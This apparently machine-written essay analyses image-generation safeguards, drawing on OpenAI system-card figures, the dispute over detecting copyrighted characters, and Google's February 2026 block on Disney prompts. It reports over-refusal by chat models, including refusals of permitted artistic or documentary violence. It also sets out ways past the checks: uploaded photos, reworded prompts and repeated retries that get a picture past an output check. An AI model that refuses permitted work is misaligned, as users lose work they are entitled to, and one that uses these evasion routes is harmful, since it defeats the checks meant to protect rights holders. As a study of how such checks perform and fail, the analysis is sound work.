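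Thinking mode produced far fewer violations than standard mode, but the checks caught a smaller share of them, so the share of all pictures that were violations and got past both checks was similar, at about 0.9% in standard mode and 0.8% in thinking mode. OpenAI doesn't explain the lower catch rate. A plausible reason is that a model trained to turn bad requests into safe ones removes the obvious violations and leaves the borderline ones, which are harder to judge. If so, a chat model that half-disguises Snoopy could also make the image harder for the output check to judge.

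These figures don't measure over-refusal. OpenAI's "safe output" score of 99% counts a picture as safe if it was harmless or if a check blocked it, so a check that blocked every picture would score 100%. The card doesn't report how many harmless pictures the checks would have blocked.

### Averages hide large differences

OpenAI's card for Images 2.5 breaks the results down by category, though not by check or by mode. It again used prompts meant to produce violations. These are some of the results for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models it tested:

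| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Violation shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Political content | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

Images 2.0 showed violations for 1.64% of the same prompts, but the improvement to 1.09% was not statistically significant.

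Among prompts that didn't end in a safe picture, a violation got past the safeguards for only about one in 170 sexual prompts, but for more than one in five prompts about wrongdoing. This comparison is rough, since some blocked prompts might have led to a harmless picture. Still, nudity is visible in the picture itself, while a diagram may look harmless in a check that doesn't take its purpose into account.

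Copyrighted characters could fall anywhere in this range. Mario is probably about as easy to spot as nudity, but a minor webcomic character is harder. The "Other" category partly covers likeness, because it includes fabricated or compromising depictions of real people. But it also includes religious figures, religious satire and attempts to defeat the safeguards, so its 1.64% doesn't measure likeness alone.

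Recognizing a real person isn't enough to decide whether to block a picture. In 2025 OpenAI began to allow images of adult public figures in GPT-4o unless the person had opted out, so a check on that system has to recognize a politician and then decide whether what the politician is doing in the picture breaks a rule.

### What refusals cost in 2025

OpenAI's 2025 card predates the current safeguards, but it is the only one of the three that measures over-refusal. OpenAI ran three tests, first with only the prompt and output blocks and then with the chat model's refusals added.

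| Test | Avoided violating output | Served permitted requests |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations from outside testers | 95.5% → 97.1% | 94.1% → 85.6% |
| Synthetic conversations | 96.9% → 97.5% | 89.9% → 83.0% |
| Prompts reflecting real-world use | 92.9% → 93.2% | 99.6% → 99.3% |

In the synthetic test, the chat model's refusals reduced violations by 0.6 percentage points, but they also reduced the share of permitted requests served by 6.9 points. On the more realistic prompts, both changes were only 0.3 points. The large drop in permitted requests served therefore seems to come mostly from requests that resemble forbidden ones. The requests for cartoon characters that people have had refused are also of this kind.

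The drop in the share of permitted requests served also varied by subject. In the outside testers' conversations, that share fell from 91.7% to 79.5% for violent, abusive or hateful imagery, but only from 91.2% to 88.4% for erotic content. OpenAI said the line between harmful gore and violence in art or documentary work was hard to draw, so a chat model that sees only the request may well refuse too many requests for artistic or documentary violence.

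These results are a reasonable argument for relying more on the output check. A chat model that draws a permitted beagle and lets a later check look for Snoopy will refuse fewer people than one that declines anything close to *Peanuts*. It will also have fewer chances to contradict itself by drawing what it has refused to draw. But this only works if the output check looks for Snoopy, and OpenAI's published results don't establish that it does.

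### The argument over recognising characters

In early 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Generative AI's end-run around copyright won't be resolved by the courts* that companies could easily stop their products from showing copyrighted characters. They considered instructions to the chat model easy to bypass, further training more reliable but imperfect, and a separate filter on the output much more robust. As evidence, they gave ChatGPT nine Midjourney pictures of copyrighted characters from Marcus and Southen's article, and it recognised all nine. They concluded that a classifier to detect and suppress such pictures would be "trivial" to build.

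Nine out of nine is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a system that recognised only 72% of such pictures would still get all nine right about one time in 20. The nine also weren't a fair sample, because Marcus and Southen had picked some of the most iconic examples they could find.

In *multimodal ChatGPT is not going to "trivially" solve Generative AI's copyright problems*, Marcus reports that Southen spent about 45 minutes giving ChatGPT other Midjourney pictures. It identified some but was vague or wrong about others, including a couple that Marcus thought his children would have recognised instantly. It also struggled with one of Southen's own artworks for the film *Jupiter Ascending*. Marcus accepted that recognition might be trivial for the most popular characters in their usual form, but not for all copyrighted material. He also expected false alarms and questioned whether a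 company like Midjourney could afford to check every picture.

Both sides were partly right. In the CopyCat experiments, GPT-4V usually judged famous characters correctly, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor on those characters. The many false alarms in the 2026 study by Hoag and colleagues support Marcus.

Cost now looks like a less serious problem. OpenAI runs a reasoning model on the images entering and leaving its generator, so a large company can evidently afford such checks, though a small company with thin margins may not be able to. There is also some demand for separate tools. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney has fought AI firms over copyright* (2026) reports that OpenArt, a video platform Disney is trying out for lyric videos, has a tool that helps flag possible infringement.

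Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held up worse than their technical argument. They thought that companies would probably fix the problem, yet VN.ai's audit and the Gruffalo test both found models still drawing protected characters in late 2026. Current models can surely recognise many of these characters, so at least some of the remaining failures must come from what companies choose to check for, or from how many false alarms they will accept. (Narayanan and Kapoor didn't think a fix would do creators much good anyway, because they saw the main harm in training on their work without paying them.)

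The dispute was about finding any copyrighted material in any picture. Refusal by rephrasing is easier to catch, because the chat model has already identified the character it declined to draw. The check only has to determine whether that character appears in the finished image.

### Google's block on Disney characters

In December 2025, Disney sent Google a 32-page letter demanding that it stop infringing Disney's copyrights. According to NDTV, the letter included pictures of Darth Vader, Iron Man and Captain America that Google's tools had made from simple text prompts. The same month, Android Authority found that Gemini would draw Mickey Mouse, Black Panther and Darth Vader, while ChatGPT refused to draw copyrighted characters.

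By February 2026 Gemini was refusing many such requests. ARY News' *Google blocks Disney-related prompts on Gemini and Nano Banana tools* (2026) describes a test by the technology site CNET. CNET asked Gemini for a happy cartoon mouse, describing Mickey's shoes, shorts and nose without naming him. Gemini declined "due to concerns from third-party content providers" and suggested editing the prompt.

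The test is good evidence that Google's block wasn't just a list of names, because a filter that searched for "Mickey Mouse" would have let this prompt through. But the test used only one prompt, which described Mickey about as clearly as anyone could without naming him.

It can't show which part of the system stopped the picture. At least three explanations fit:

- The chat model recognised Mickey from the description and declined.
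- An input check recognised him in the text.
- The image model drew him and an output check blocked the picture.

The refusal message doesn't show whether the block came from a check of the prompt or of the finished image. Its suggestion to edit the prompt sounds like an input check, but Gemini gave the same message when asked for Elsa by name, and Google could easily use one message for every kind of block.

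Another test from the same month makes it less likely that Gemini reliably checked its output for Mickey. In *Google Gemini Blocking Disney-Related Generative Content, But Testing Proves Otherwise*, an article for a Disney fan site, Haughton reports that Gemini refused Elsa, Bambi, Darth Vader, Spider-Man and Moana, but drew Mickey, Minnie and Donald Duck at Disney parks when asked for them by name. An output check for Mickey should have stopped the pictures of him, whatever the prompt. In the other test, within a few weeks of this one, Gemini refused to draw Mickey when the prompt didn't name him. Google may have been changing the block between the two tests, or may have treated Disney's oldest characters differently.

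The block was also weaker when users supplied a picture. TechRadar's *Disney acaba de desactivar las sugerencias de imágenes generadas por IA* mentions users who got a toy version of Buzz Lightyear after uploading a photo of the character. This too suggests Google was mostly checking text, although an output check might have mistakenly let the toy through.

Repeating one prompt many times would help to separate these explanations. A fixed text filter should give the same answer every time, whereas an output check should block some pictures and pass others, depending on what the image model drew. The number of pictures returned is another clue. In *API Issue*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer says that a request for several pictures sometimes returns fewer, with no reason given. An output check would produce that result, but an input check would normally stop the whole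 request.

Gemini declined CNET's request and, as far as ARY News reports, didn't offer another mouse, so none of this was refusal by rephrasing. But the block shows that a large product can refuse a description that leaves out the name, which it would have to do to stop a chat model's reworded prompt.

### Public-domain and original work

Recognising Mickey Mouse in a picture isn't enough to determine whether the picture is allowed. A check that blocked every Mickey would also block the public-domain version of 1928. Telling that version from later ones is harder than recognising Mickey, because they share most of his identifying features. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues for judging copyright harm by what a model produces, but also for measures that follow copyright law, including the difference between strong and weak protection. A check that only recognises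 the character examines what the model produced but doesn't apply those legal distinctions.

A picture also doesn't show whether anyone had permission to make it. Disney's December 2025 deal with OpenAI was meant to let OpenAI's products draw some of Disney's characters. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood studios have sued over AI* (2026), Google had also approached Disney and other studios about licences but had not reached an agreement by the end of August 2026. Under such a licence, the same picture of Elsa could be allowed in one product and forbidden in another, so the check would have to take into account which product the picture was for.

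False alarms are most likely to affect people whose original work happens to look familiar. Nunes, in *False Positive in Image Safety Filters*, writes that Google's system blocked pictures he was making from family portraits he owned, even after he removed his signature to avoid copyright flags. He suspected the filter had mistaken heavy paint texture for sensitive content, but nothing in his account confirms this. In *API Issue*, a developer says that OpenAI's interface rejected requests that always succeeded in ChatGPT. Such complaints are easy to find, but neither of these shows how often false alarms happen.

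Even a good check can block mostly innocent pictures when protected characters are rare. The share of blocks that are correct is

*sp* / [*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)],

where *p* is the share of pictures that show a protected character, *s* is the share of those that the check catches, and *f* is the share of other pictures that it wrongly blocks. Suppose *s* is 90% and *f* is 3%. If one picture in 200 shows a protected character, then out of 100,000 pictures the check correctly blocks 450 and wrongly blocks 2,985. Only 13% of its blocks are correct.

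The results are very different for pictures drawn after a refusal. If 40% of these substitutes show the target, as in the invented evaluation results above, the check correctly blocks 360 out of 1,000 and wrongly blocks 18. About 95% of its blocks are correct, and the share of displayed substitutes that show the target falls from 40% to about 6%.

A developer could therefore use a strict check after refusals and a more lenient one elsewhere. When the chat model declines to draw a character, it would pass the character's name to the output check. The check would first ask a vision-language model what the picture shows, without giving it the name, and then compare the answer with the declined character. For an obscure character, it could compare the picture with reference images instead. Nobody seems to have published a test of this, but current products already have all the parts it needs.

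This would work less well for other targets. A general model probably wouldn't recognise a private person like Vanniall, and a check that could identify private individuals from their faces would create a serious privacy problem. If the system has used her photographs, though, it could compare the new picture with them. There is no agreed point at which resemblance to an artist's style becomes imitation, and OpenAI's 2025 rule against living artists' styles applied to the user's request.

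Repeated attempts can defeat an output check too. In standard mode, OpenAI's output check missed 17% of violating pictures whose prompts had passed the input check. At that rate, five independent attempts to draw the same Snoopy have a 61% chance of getting at least one picture through. Retrying is still less dangerous than with an input check, because rewording the prompt usually isn't enough to pass an output check, and one way to pass is to change the dog itself.
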